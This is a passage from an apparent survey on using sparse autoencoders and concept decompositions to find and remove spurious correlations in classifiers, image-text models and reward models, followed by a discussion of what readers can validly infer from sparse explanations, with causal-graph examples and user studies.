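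They then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the biased set, without using the SAE. It reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. However, the new classifier read an earlier layer than the original one, and on the original layer the deletion gave only 86.5% accuracy.

One reply is that deleting words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT doesn't require this, because a person reading through the influential latents could discover the problem there. That would be an advantage, but this experiment hardly tests it, since the researchers built the training set around gender. The critics accept that SHIFT may be a good method and fault only the dataset. A stronger test would use a bias with no telltale words, such as a preference for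 answers that agree with the user over answers that are correct.

### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), turns the SHIFT experiment into a score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR):

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

All three accuracies are measured on balanced test data. A_base is the accuracy of a classifier trained on biased data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means the ablation didn't change accuracy, and 1 means it recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias. The score is negative if the ablation lowered accuracy. For the biographies, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

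In the benchmark, a program chooses the latents using labels for the spurious attribute, so the score doesn't depend on whether a person could have recognised those latents. Brzozowski and Chung (*Aligned Training*, 2026) interpret a high score as evidence that the SAE has isolated the spurious attribute in separate latents, which an edit can remove without harming the target concept.

That is reasonable, but the score uses average accuracy, so it can miss a failure in one group. In the table above, the latents chosen by a person and those chosen with test labels would both score 0.86, although their worst-group accuracies differ by 13 points. A high score also doesn't show that the attribute has become unreadable, because the classifier may have stopped using it.

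Brzozowski and Chung used SCR to test a change to SAE training. Each latent has an encoder direction eⱼ, which determines how strongly an input activates it, as well as a decoder direction dⱼ. They found that the product eⱼ·dⱼ is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. Their method aligns the two directions by fixing the product at 1 for every latent. With about 65,000 latents, this raised the SCR score on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and the new method was better by a growing margin above that. A higher L0 means more active latents, so alignment helped more on Gemma when the SAE was less selective, which is the opposite of what they suggest.

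### Projection along encoder directions

The product eⱼ·dⱼ also matters for editing. Suppose an edit subtracts one active latent's contribution, zⱼdⱼ, from an embedding. If the edited embedding then goes through the SAE again, the latent's new activation is

zⱼ(1 − eⱼ·dⱼ)

This is zero only if the product is 1. If the product is 0.3, 70% of the activation remains, because the subtraction removes what the latent adds to the reconstruction but not everything it responds to in the embedding.

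Bărbălau and colleagues therefore edit along encoder directions in a method they call Select-and-Project. They choose the 16 latents whose values before thresholding differ most between images of men and women. A logistic regression then learns a weight wⱼ for each, and the weights combine the encoder directions into a single gender axis:

v = Σ wⱼeⱼ

x′ = x − (v·x / v·v) v

The second formula removes each embedding's component along v. The table shows results for CelebA. A lower KL divergence means the gender balance of the search results is closer to the dataset's. The last column gives the worst group's ROC-AUC for hair colour.

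| Edit | KL divergence | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Latents zeroed, chosen by a linear probe | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Latents zeroed, chosen by difference between groups | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Encoder directions projected out without combining them | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Dense gender direction projected out | 0.146 | 0.754 |

Bărbălau and colleagues report that their method, Select-and-Project, is 3.2 times better than ordinary SAE editing (0.079 versus 0.260). However, ordinary editing did worse than no edit, and its result varied widely between runs. Select-and-Project improved KL divergence by a factor of 1.4 over no edit, but zeroing improved it more when both methods chose latents in the same way. On FairFace, Select-and-Project beat zeroing by a factor of only 1.2.

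The better argument for Select-and-Project is that it kept the information about hair colour that zeroing destroyed (last column). Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the latents represent mixtures such as "human and male" and "human and female", so removing them also removes traits that all people share, such as hair. The regression gives the two kinds of latent opposite signs, so adding them up cancels the shared part and leaves roughly "male minus female".

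The final edit isn't sparse, because v is one direction in the original embedding space. The SAE's only role is to restrict v to combinations of 16 encoder directions. In the last row of the table, a classifier learned a gender direction directly from the embeddings, without that restriction, and projecting it out made the gender balance worse. Bărbălau and colleagues think the restriction keeps v from picking up attributes that merely correlate with gender.

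Methods that edit the search query instead of the images also perform well. OrthoProj, which removes the gender direction from the caption, reached a divergence of 0.071 on CelebA, slightly better than Select-and-Project, but raised divergence on FairFace from 0.130 to 0.340. BendVLM moves the caption embedding until it is equally close to reference images of men and women. It reached 0.019 on CelebA and 0.010 on FairFace, far below any SAE edit alone. Adding Select-and-Project to BendVLM lowered these to 0.010 and 0.008, though the FairFace improvement is within the margin of error.

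### DIAL for image-text models

Select-and-Project needs reference images with gender labels. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, try to do without labels. A user of their method, DIAL, only has to name the spurious attributes, such as "male" and "female". CLIP's own zero-shot predictions divide the images into those with the attribute and those without, and each latent gets the score

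S(j) = (average activation with the attribute − average activation without it) × cos(dⱼ, t)

where t is the embedding of a caption that names the attribute. A latent scores high if it responds to the attribute and its direction also resembles the caption. DIAL keeps the highest-scoring latents and projects their directions out of the embedding. It does so only for images that seem out of place in their predicted class, judging by the class average and the nearest neighbours.

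A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need the names. It sets each latent to zero in turn and selects those that most often change the predicted class of images that seem out of place.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. GroupPrompt writes the groups into the captions, Ideal Words averages captions that combine each class with each spurious attribute, and Orth-Cali is a dense projection. Guimard and colleagues tested SEM on different models, so the baselines here differ from those given earlier.

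| Method | Waterbirds, larger model | Waterbirds, smaller model | CelebA, larger model | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.9% | 41.4% | 73.4% | 42.2% |
| GroupPrompt | 10.4% | 43.5% | 68.9% | 12.1% |
| Ideal Words | 64.2% | 60.3% | 76.7% | 41.4% |
| Orth-Cali | 58.6% | 55.0% | 77.7% | 21.4% |
| DIAL | 68.7% | 52.8% | 85.2% | 68.4% |
| DIAL+ | 69.2% | 42.3% | 85.2% | 65.5% |

DIAL did best on the skin lesions, where the other methods were least reliable. CLIP-type models rely on artefacts in these images. Dense projection halved worst-group accuracy, while DIAL raised it by 26 points. But on Waterbirds with the smaller model, averaging captions beat DIAL by more than seven points. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds vary too much for a short description to capture.

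Labels still help when available. TIE, a method that shifts image embeddings along spurious directions, reached 78.8% on Waterbirds with the larger model when it had each image's background label. On a COVID-19 dataset, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy only from 44.8% to 48.3%. Those figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so the gain may come from a single image.

DIAL edits SAE reconstructions, but its main comparison doesn't include the unedited reconstruction. Some of the changes could therefore come from reconstruction error, as they did in the face-search experiments of An and colleagues. DIAL uses Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstruct CLIP embeddings closely, so reconstruction error probably explains little of the largest gains.

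### SteerRM for reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Many reward models give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when a plainer answer is more accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this bias without retraining the reward model.

In one experiment, a language model wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in their Markdown formatting. The ten latents with the largest and most consistent increase in activity on the formatted versions were then set to zero. The best candidates were mostly in the second to fourth layers of the edited model, where one would expect to find surface features of the text.

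The test, RM-Bench, asks whether a reward model prefers the correct answer to an incorrect one. In its Easy split the correct answer has the better formatting, in the Hard split the incorrect answer does, and in the Normal split both have the same formatting. These are average accuracies over six reward models:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
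| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference vector subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM gained 7.3 points on Hard and lost 5.1 on Easy. A weaker preference for formatting should produce both changes, because formatting had been helping on Easy. The small loss on Normal suggests the edit did little damage to the model's judgement of content. But much of the bias remains. The gap between Easy and Hard fell only from about 42 points to 30, and the 53.5% accuracy on Hard is barely better than chance.

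The dense baseline in the last row did far worse overall. It subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from the activations at each edited layer. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse decomposition, but this baseline is too crude to establish that. It makes the same subtraction whether or not the answer contains formatting. The difference at a later layer also includes much of what earlier layers had already added, so repeating the subtraction probably overcorrects. In two of the six models, the bias reversed, with about 20% accuracy on Easy and 81% on Hard. Projecting out the direction, or subtracting a smaller multiple of it, would have been a fairer comparison.

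The same procedure worked for politeness in one reward model. Adding polite phrases to the incorrect answers lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

### Balanced data

Another option is to change the classifier's training data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this with several ways of separating concepts during training. Their networks, which use no SAEs, compress an image into four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the confounder, and extra training terms discourage the two pairs from sharing information.

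In one experiment, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers selected training images so that the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on images with the pattern reversed. They also measured how well a simple classifier could predict sex from the two numbers for the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

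| Training method | AUROC for diagnosis, pattern reversed | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing, which means showing the network the rare combinations more often, recovered nearly all the lost performance. Its differences from the two best methods were well within the variation between runs. Sex could still be read from the network after rebalancing, so the network encoded it but relied on it much less. The two best methods removed most of the remaining trace. On retinal scans with artificial noise as the confounder, combining the penalty with rebalancing did better than rebalancing alone, reaching 0.98 compared with 0.90.

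These results make rebalancing a hard baseline for any edit to beat. But rebalancing requires labels for the confounder and at least some examples that break the pattern, and SHIFT's training set had no such examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with chest X-rays that also had none. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with balanced data. Training guided by SAE latents that a language model had flagged as spurious matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases.

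### Null results for SAE probes

Research on probes gives another reason to compare sparse edits with simple methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers trained on SAE latents improve on the methods practitioners already have. According to Bărbălau and colleagues, adding SAE probes gave no consistent overall advantage. Bărbălau and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. In an unlearning study they cite, editing many latents had side effects at least as large as those of existing methods.

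The null results for probes concern prediction, whereas an edit should remove one concept and leave others intact. A probe for gender may use hair as a clue and still predict gender well, but an edit along the same direction would damage the information about hair. SAEs could therefore be useful for editing even if they don't improve prediction, and the comparison between Select-and-Project and the dense gender direction is some evidence for this. Still, the null results are a reason not to assume that latents separate concepts better than an ordinary linear direction does.

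### How edits fail

A concept may be spread over many latents. Suppose that 20 latents each differ on average between men and women by half a standard deviation, and that they are otherwise independent and normally distributed. A classifier that uses all 20 can then predict gender with about 87% accuracy, and setting ten of them to zero lowers this only to about 79%. The failed ablations in the clinical study fit this pattern, and so may the SpLiCE edit that removed the words for glasses.

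Yalavarthi and colleagues found projection more effective than zeroing, and they think this is because zeroing leaves related latents that nobody identified. Projecting out a direction removes every latent's contribution along it. This includes contributions from latents for legitimate concepts with similar directions, so projection may remove more task content than zeroing does.

Sun and colleagues saw a clear loss of task content when they reused latents across reward models. They chose formatting latents on one reward model and applied the same edit to five others built on the same language model. On one of these, Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard split but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on the Normal split, where formatting can't affect the choice. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%, whereas latents chosen on Tulu itself had raised it to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest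 that the transferred latents may also have carried information about clarity or structure that Tulu used.

Some of the unwanted information may be in the reconstruction error, which editing the latents does not change. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the SHIFT experiment with an SAE specialised for rare concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose by 12.5% compared with SHIFT's general SAE, and the classifier's output matched gender less often. The specialised SAE had latents for some of what the general one had left in its error. SteerRM avoids this problem by discarding the error, but the reward model then runs on an imperfect copy of its activations. Reconstruction got much worse in later layers, so Sun and colleagues edited only the first ten.

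An edit can also stop working when the data change. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an SAE trained on text in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. They argue that a latent linking the two, which might seem an obvious target for an edit, may have a different function in text without the correlation, or that other latents may matter more there. They did not measure this, but it is a good reason to test an edit on data without the correlation.

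Finally, people usually edit only the biases they thought to look for. SHIFT relies on a person recognising an irrelevant latent, and a poor label can prevent that. One of SteerRM's formatting latents responds to the asterisks that mark bold type, but its automatic label is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Automatic detection isn't reliable either. On Waterbirds with the smaller model, DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point, while DIAL, which was given information about the backgrounds, raised it by 11 points.

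Reducing a known bias can strengthen another that nobody is measuring. Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address this problem. For example, an edit that reduces gender bias could make a classifier rely more on age. Measuring accuracy by age group before and after the edit would show whether this happened.

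## What a reader may conclude from a sparse explanation

The tests and edits described so far usually reach other people as a report, often with a short list of components beside each prediction. Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, and the strongest component on the list has the label "chest drain". A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert through the chest wall to let out trapped air or fluid. A reader could take any of four claims from this list, and each needs different evidence:

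| Claim | In the example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is in the input | The X-ray shows a chest drain | Someone who hasn't seen the list looks at the X-ray |
| The encoder represents the concept | The embedding contains information about the drain | A classifier detects drains from embeddings, using X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs vary independently |
| The model's output depends on the concept | Without the drain, the model would give a lower probability of collapse | The prediction changes after ablation of the component, or after someone erases the drain from the X-ray |
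| The concept causes the outcome in the world | Chest drains make lungs collapse | A clinical trial, or patient records combined with defensible assumptions about what causes what |

Good evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. SpLiCE listed "doll" for photographs of real people in kimonos, so a listed component doesn't prove that the object is in the picture. The hand count in the CIFAR100 audit established that many photographs showed women in swimwear, but not that any classifier relied on this. In the clinical study, the paired notes showed that a patient's stated race changed the models' answers about cocaine abuse, but this is not evidence that race causes cocaine abuse.

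### The chest drain in a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly causes the second. A simple graph for the hospital example looks like this:

```
fluid around lung --> chest drain --> tube on X-ray --------+
                           ^                                |
                           |                                +--> embedding --> prediction
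                           |                                |
                    collapsed lung --> lung edge on X-ray --+
                           |
                           v
                  label in the record
```

The collapsed lung leads to both the drain and the label the model learns to predict, so the drain predicts the label without causing it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and 80 of them already have a drain. Another 18 patients have a drain because of fluid around the lung instead. A model that detects only the drain classifies 962 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but it misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapse, who need the diagnosis most.

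A drain raises this model's predicted probability of a collapsed lung, but the figures provide no evidence that drains make lungs collapse. Doctors insert a drain to help a collapsed lung expand again.

A component with a negative weight can mislead in the same way. Fluid also shows up on X-rays, although the graph leaves out that arrow for simplicity. A better model could learn that a drain together with fluid usually means no collapse, and so give "fluid" a negative weight. A reader might then conclude that fluid around the lung protects it from collapse.

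Simulated data show how easily this happens. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, fitted a linear model to five features and obtained

ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

This model explained 94% of the variance in y. The five features look about equally important, but only x₁ and x₂ cause y. The coefficients fit a graph in which y causes x₄ and x₅, and x₃ also causes one of them, say x₄. Every link has strength 1, and every variable has noise with variance 1. This makes x₁ + x₂, x₄ − x₃ and x₅ equally good estimates of y, and the best prediction is their average. Each feature therefore gets a weight close to one third, with a minus sign for x₃. In the hospital example, the drain corresponds to x₄ and the fluid to x₃.

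### When a model's weights do identify causes

Under strict conditions, changing a feature in a model can identify a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average effect of switching a feature Xᵢ from 0 to 1 while all the other features keep their values x′:

average of P(y | Xᵢ = 1, x′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, x′)

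They prove that this average is nonzero for the direct causes of y and for nothing else, provided that four conditions hold:

- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal graph.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome, even indirectly.

The method still works when every unobserved cause has an observed stand-in, though it produces some false positives. If any unobserved cause lacks a stand-in, the results cannot be read causally.

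The chest drain violates the last condition because it is an effect of the collapsed lung. The edge of the lung on the X-ray violates it too, yet it is a legitimate sign of the disease. Nearly everything an X-ray shows about a disease is an effect of that disease, so most components of even a perfect diagnostic model would represent something other than a cause. The causal direction is the same for the drain and the lung edge, but the lung edge is a better basis for diagnosis because it is also visible in untreated patients.

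Cheng and colleagues also consider image classification, where they treat the contents of an image as causes of its label. If a radiologist labels an X-ray by looking at it, seeing a tube might contribute to the decision to write "collapsed lung". The tube would then be a cause of the label, though still not of the disease. A report should therefore specify whether "outcome" means the patient's condition or the label.

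### What people infer from explanations

The distinction between these claims matters because readers tend to infer more than an explanation contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 200 people in the United Kingdom judged explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. About 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The study used two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, so that every explanation accurately described its model.

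Each participant saw four types of explanation. For each type, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", only one of which could be decided from the explanation. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was overall. It showed which feature was most important, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each feature's effect.

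With the bar chart, 68% answered correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it did not, the published regression implies that only about 20% correctly chose "cannot infer", which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. On statements that an explanation could not settle, people did best with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the prediction, but only 39% were right. With the bar chart, people who wrongly chose another answer over "cannot infer" were more confident than those who avoided this mistake. Some may have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer", which would exaggerate the effect, but readers of a real report are not offered that option.

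These mistakes were about the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested beliefs about the world. They asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group learned nothing about any AI system. Another learned that a system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated how well each of nine factors predicts salary and said whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

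In the first experiment, with 93 participants, people who read the explanations gave significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups. Their ratings of how well the factors predict salary did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The explanations apparently changed people's beliefs about causes but not about prediction. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 participants.

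The second experiment also tested a correction, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not the causes of a higher salary. Among participants who read it, the recommendations fell to a level not significantly different from that of people who had seen no explanation. But they saw the note on its own page and again before the questions, so a single sentence in a report's limitations section would probably have less effect.

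This result applies to sparse explanations because ablation results are naturally reported as counterfactuals, such as "if the drain component had been zero, the model would not have diagnosed a collapse". Such a statement is better supported than a bare list of components, but it may also be more likely to change what readers believe about medicine.

Both studies tested mainly lay people, and neither used lists of components. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what people infer from concept lists or SAE latents, so we don't know whether short lists of named components make these mistakes more or less common. Xuan and colleagues found the most over-interpretation with the explanations that people understood best, so readers may also over-interpret lists designed to be easy to read.

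### Spurious signals that nobody suspects

A reader can also miss a problem that the explanation does contain. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training models on images with an artificial shortcut. In a dataset of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to all the images of children before puberty. For other models, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as biased if adding the shortcut to images it had placed in other classes made it move more than 85% of them to the class linked with the shortcut.

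The study compared three types of explanation. Attribution methods such as SmoothGrad highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. Influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the attribution methods and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes, but neither detected the blur reliably. When they gave TCAV only the ordinary clinical concepts, its rankings for biased and normal models did not differ significantly. The attribution methods also often highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the tag alone, their explanations of the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the biased model and still 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one.

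The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, warning |
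|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the biased models without a warning, and that even with a warning, only TCAV users rejected them. That is a fair summary, although SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating for biased models by a point without a warning. The explanations may have made people uneasy without helping them identify what was wrong.

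A sparse decomposition might do better, because a latent for hospital tags could appear on the list even if no user had thought of tags. SAE research offers some support, since Dreyer and colleagues traced 57 spurious correlations to latents in CLIP, but they are specialists who were looking for errors. A background blur may also have no latent or word of its own, much like the camera traces that CLIP encodes. Repeating the blind study with component lists would directly test whether a decomposition does better.

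### Predicting a model from a short list

The best evidence that short lists help people comes from a related method. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a network's encoder but replaced its last layer, a linear classifier that usually combines thousands of features. They trained the new classifier with an elastic net penalty on its weights β:

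λ[(1 − α)‖β‖²/2 + α‖β‖₁]

The second term is the L1 penalty that SpLiCE and many SAEs use. Here it makes the classifier sparse but leaves the encoder's features unchanged. On ImageNet, an accurate classifier needed only about 20 features per class, compared with 2,048 in the original.

A short list is a much more complete account of the sparse classifier than of the dense one. The table gives ImageNet accuracy when each classifier could use only some of its features:

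| Features used | Dense classifier | Sparse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Ten with the largest weights | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All the others | 55.2% | 10.8% |

Someone who read only the top ten features of the dense classifier would miss a large part of what it does.

In the human experiment, online workers saw visualisations and weights for five features that a classifier used for an unnamed class. They guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse classifier and 35.6% with the dense one; chance was 33.3%. Because the workers did not know the class, they could not succeed by recognising the object. The experiment shows that people can use a short list of features to predict a model's output, but it did not test whether they draw conclusions that the list doesn't support.

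The sparse classifiers also revealed a bias in Debiased-BERT, a toxic-comment detector trained not to treat words for religions, nationalities or sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the version with a sparse last layer, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity. Wong and colleagues then added "christianity" to toxic comments that this version had classified correctly, and its answer changed to "non-toxic" in 74.4% of cases. The original dense model also classified 62.2% of the edited comments as non-toxic, so the sparse layer alone did not cause the effect. Researchers already suspected that identity words biased this type of model, but a bias towards "non-toxic" was new.

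On ImageNet, workers were not given a list of biases to look for. They looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the images shared, and judged whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. They found "chainlink fence" behind ballplayers and "water" around snorkels. When the researchers added these patterns to other images, the sparse classifier's prediction changed to the associated class.

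A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues. The workers judged one feature at a time, deciding whether it was part of the object, whereas the participants in the dog-breed study judged a whole model. The person in the SHIFT experiment also judged latents one by one. A report may therefore work better if its readers have to decide whether each component belongs to the task, rather than notice on their own one that doesn't.

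These results are from 2021, and later methods use words or SAE latents instead of the encoder's own features. The human experiment is just as relevant now, but it applies most directly to a classifier that receives only the listed components.

### Naming shortcuts in a classifier's weights

BEE looks for unsuspected shortcuts without needing images on which the model fails. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that an audit of a dataset, such as SpLiCE's, cannot show which correlations in the data a model has learned, so BEE examines the classifier's weights.

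It starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, in which the weights for each class are the text embedding of its name. Training then moves these weights, partly towards real features of the class and partly towards whatever else is common in its images. To find out where they have moved, BEE captions the training images, extracts phrases from the captions, and removes those that refer to the classes themselves. Each remaining phrase, with text embedding c, gets a score for class k:

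s(k, c) = wₖ·c − min over all classes k′ of wₖ′·c

A phrase scores high for class k if that class's weights point towards it far more than the weights of the class it fits least. The highest-scoring phrases are candidates for spurious correlations.

For ImageNet's "fire truck" class, one candidate was "firemen". To test it, the researchers used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures for each of two prompts, a peafowl alone and a peafowl with firemen. A CLIP model trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in 100% of the first set and 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". For a Mexican hairless dog, adding a man with a newspaper reduced recognition from 47.5% to 0.9%, and 36.6% of the answers were "crossword".

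These effects are very large, and they appear in the model's output, not just in a suspicious weight. But the second prompt changes more than one thing. The bird may be smaller in a picture with people, and a generator asked for firemen may sometimes draw part of a fire truck. Testing pictures of a peafowl with farmers and checking for trucks in the background would help isolate the effect of the firemen. The published examples are also striking, so they do not show how often BEE's candidates matter.

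On Waterbirds, adding BEE's phrases to the captions raised zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 35.2% to 50.3%, slightly more than the 48.1% achieved with concepts from SpLiCE. On CelebA the gain was only 0.3 points.

BEE can identify only concepts that appear in its captions, which rules out most camera traces. Its definition of a spurious correlation also covers only concepts with no causal relation to the class. This is a problem in the hospital example, because a chest drain is causally related to the condition it treats, yet it is the shortcut an auditor would want to find. In practice the filter removes mainly examples of the class itself, so "chest drain" would probably stay on the list, but a stricter filter could remove it.

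### Sentences that claim only what was tested

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) collected three examples of misleading causal claims from applied papers. The first is that a feature caused a prediction. The second is that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution, which is its calculated share of the prediction. The third is a ranking of features by their importance for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that standard attribution methods support none of these claims without strong extra assumptions.

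The survey excludes SAEs and concept methods, for which the sentence about raising a feature by one unit can sometimes be correct. If a linear classifier receives only the component weights, adding 1 to one weight while keeping the others fixed changes the score by exactly that component's coefficient. But adding a real tube to an X-ray would probably change several components at once, so the coefficient doesn't predict how the diagnosis would change.

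The table rewrites three sentences that could appear in a report on the hospital's model. The test results are invented.

| Misleading sentence | What the researchers did | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The model diagnosed a collapsed lung because it saw a chest drain." | Listed the strongest components and checked one label | "The strongest component was one that we labelled 'chest drain'. It was active on 46 of 50 X-rays with a drain and 3 of 50 without. We did not test whether it affects the diagnosis." |
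| "The model ignores the patient's sex." | Looked for sex among the ten strongest components | "None of the ten strongest components had a label related to sex. We did not test the other components or the reconstruction error, which the classifier also receives." |
| "Chest drains increase the risk of a collapsed lung." | Erased the drain from 200 X-rays | "Erasing the drain lowered the model's average predicted probability of collapse from 0.81 to 0.46. Erasing an equal area elsewhere lowered it to 0.79. This describes the model, not the effect of drains on patients." |

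The accurate sentences are longer, and a summary may not have room for all of them. In that case, it is safer to leave out a result than to state it without its qualifications.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which covers the exact output under study, the definition of a feature, random seeds and known failure modes. Adapted to sparse decompositions, a report should disclose:

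- the model, the layer and the exact output that the explanation concerns
- the source of the dictionary, its size, the average L0 and, for an SAE, whether the main components reappear with another random seed
- the reconstruction error for each group, and whether the classifier receives the original embedding, the reconstruction or only the component weights
- how many active components the list leaves out
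- how each label was chosen, and how often the component responds to counterexamples
- every edit, its strength, and the results for the unedited reconstruction and for random components
- accuracy for each group before and after any edit, with the number of inputs
- which of the four claims the evidence supports, stated beside the result, where readers are most likely to see it
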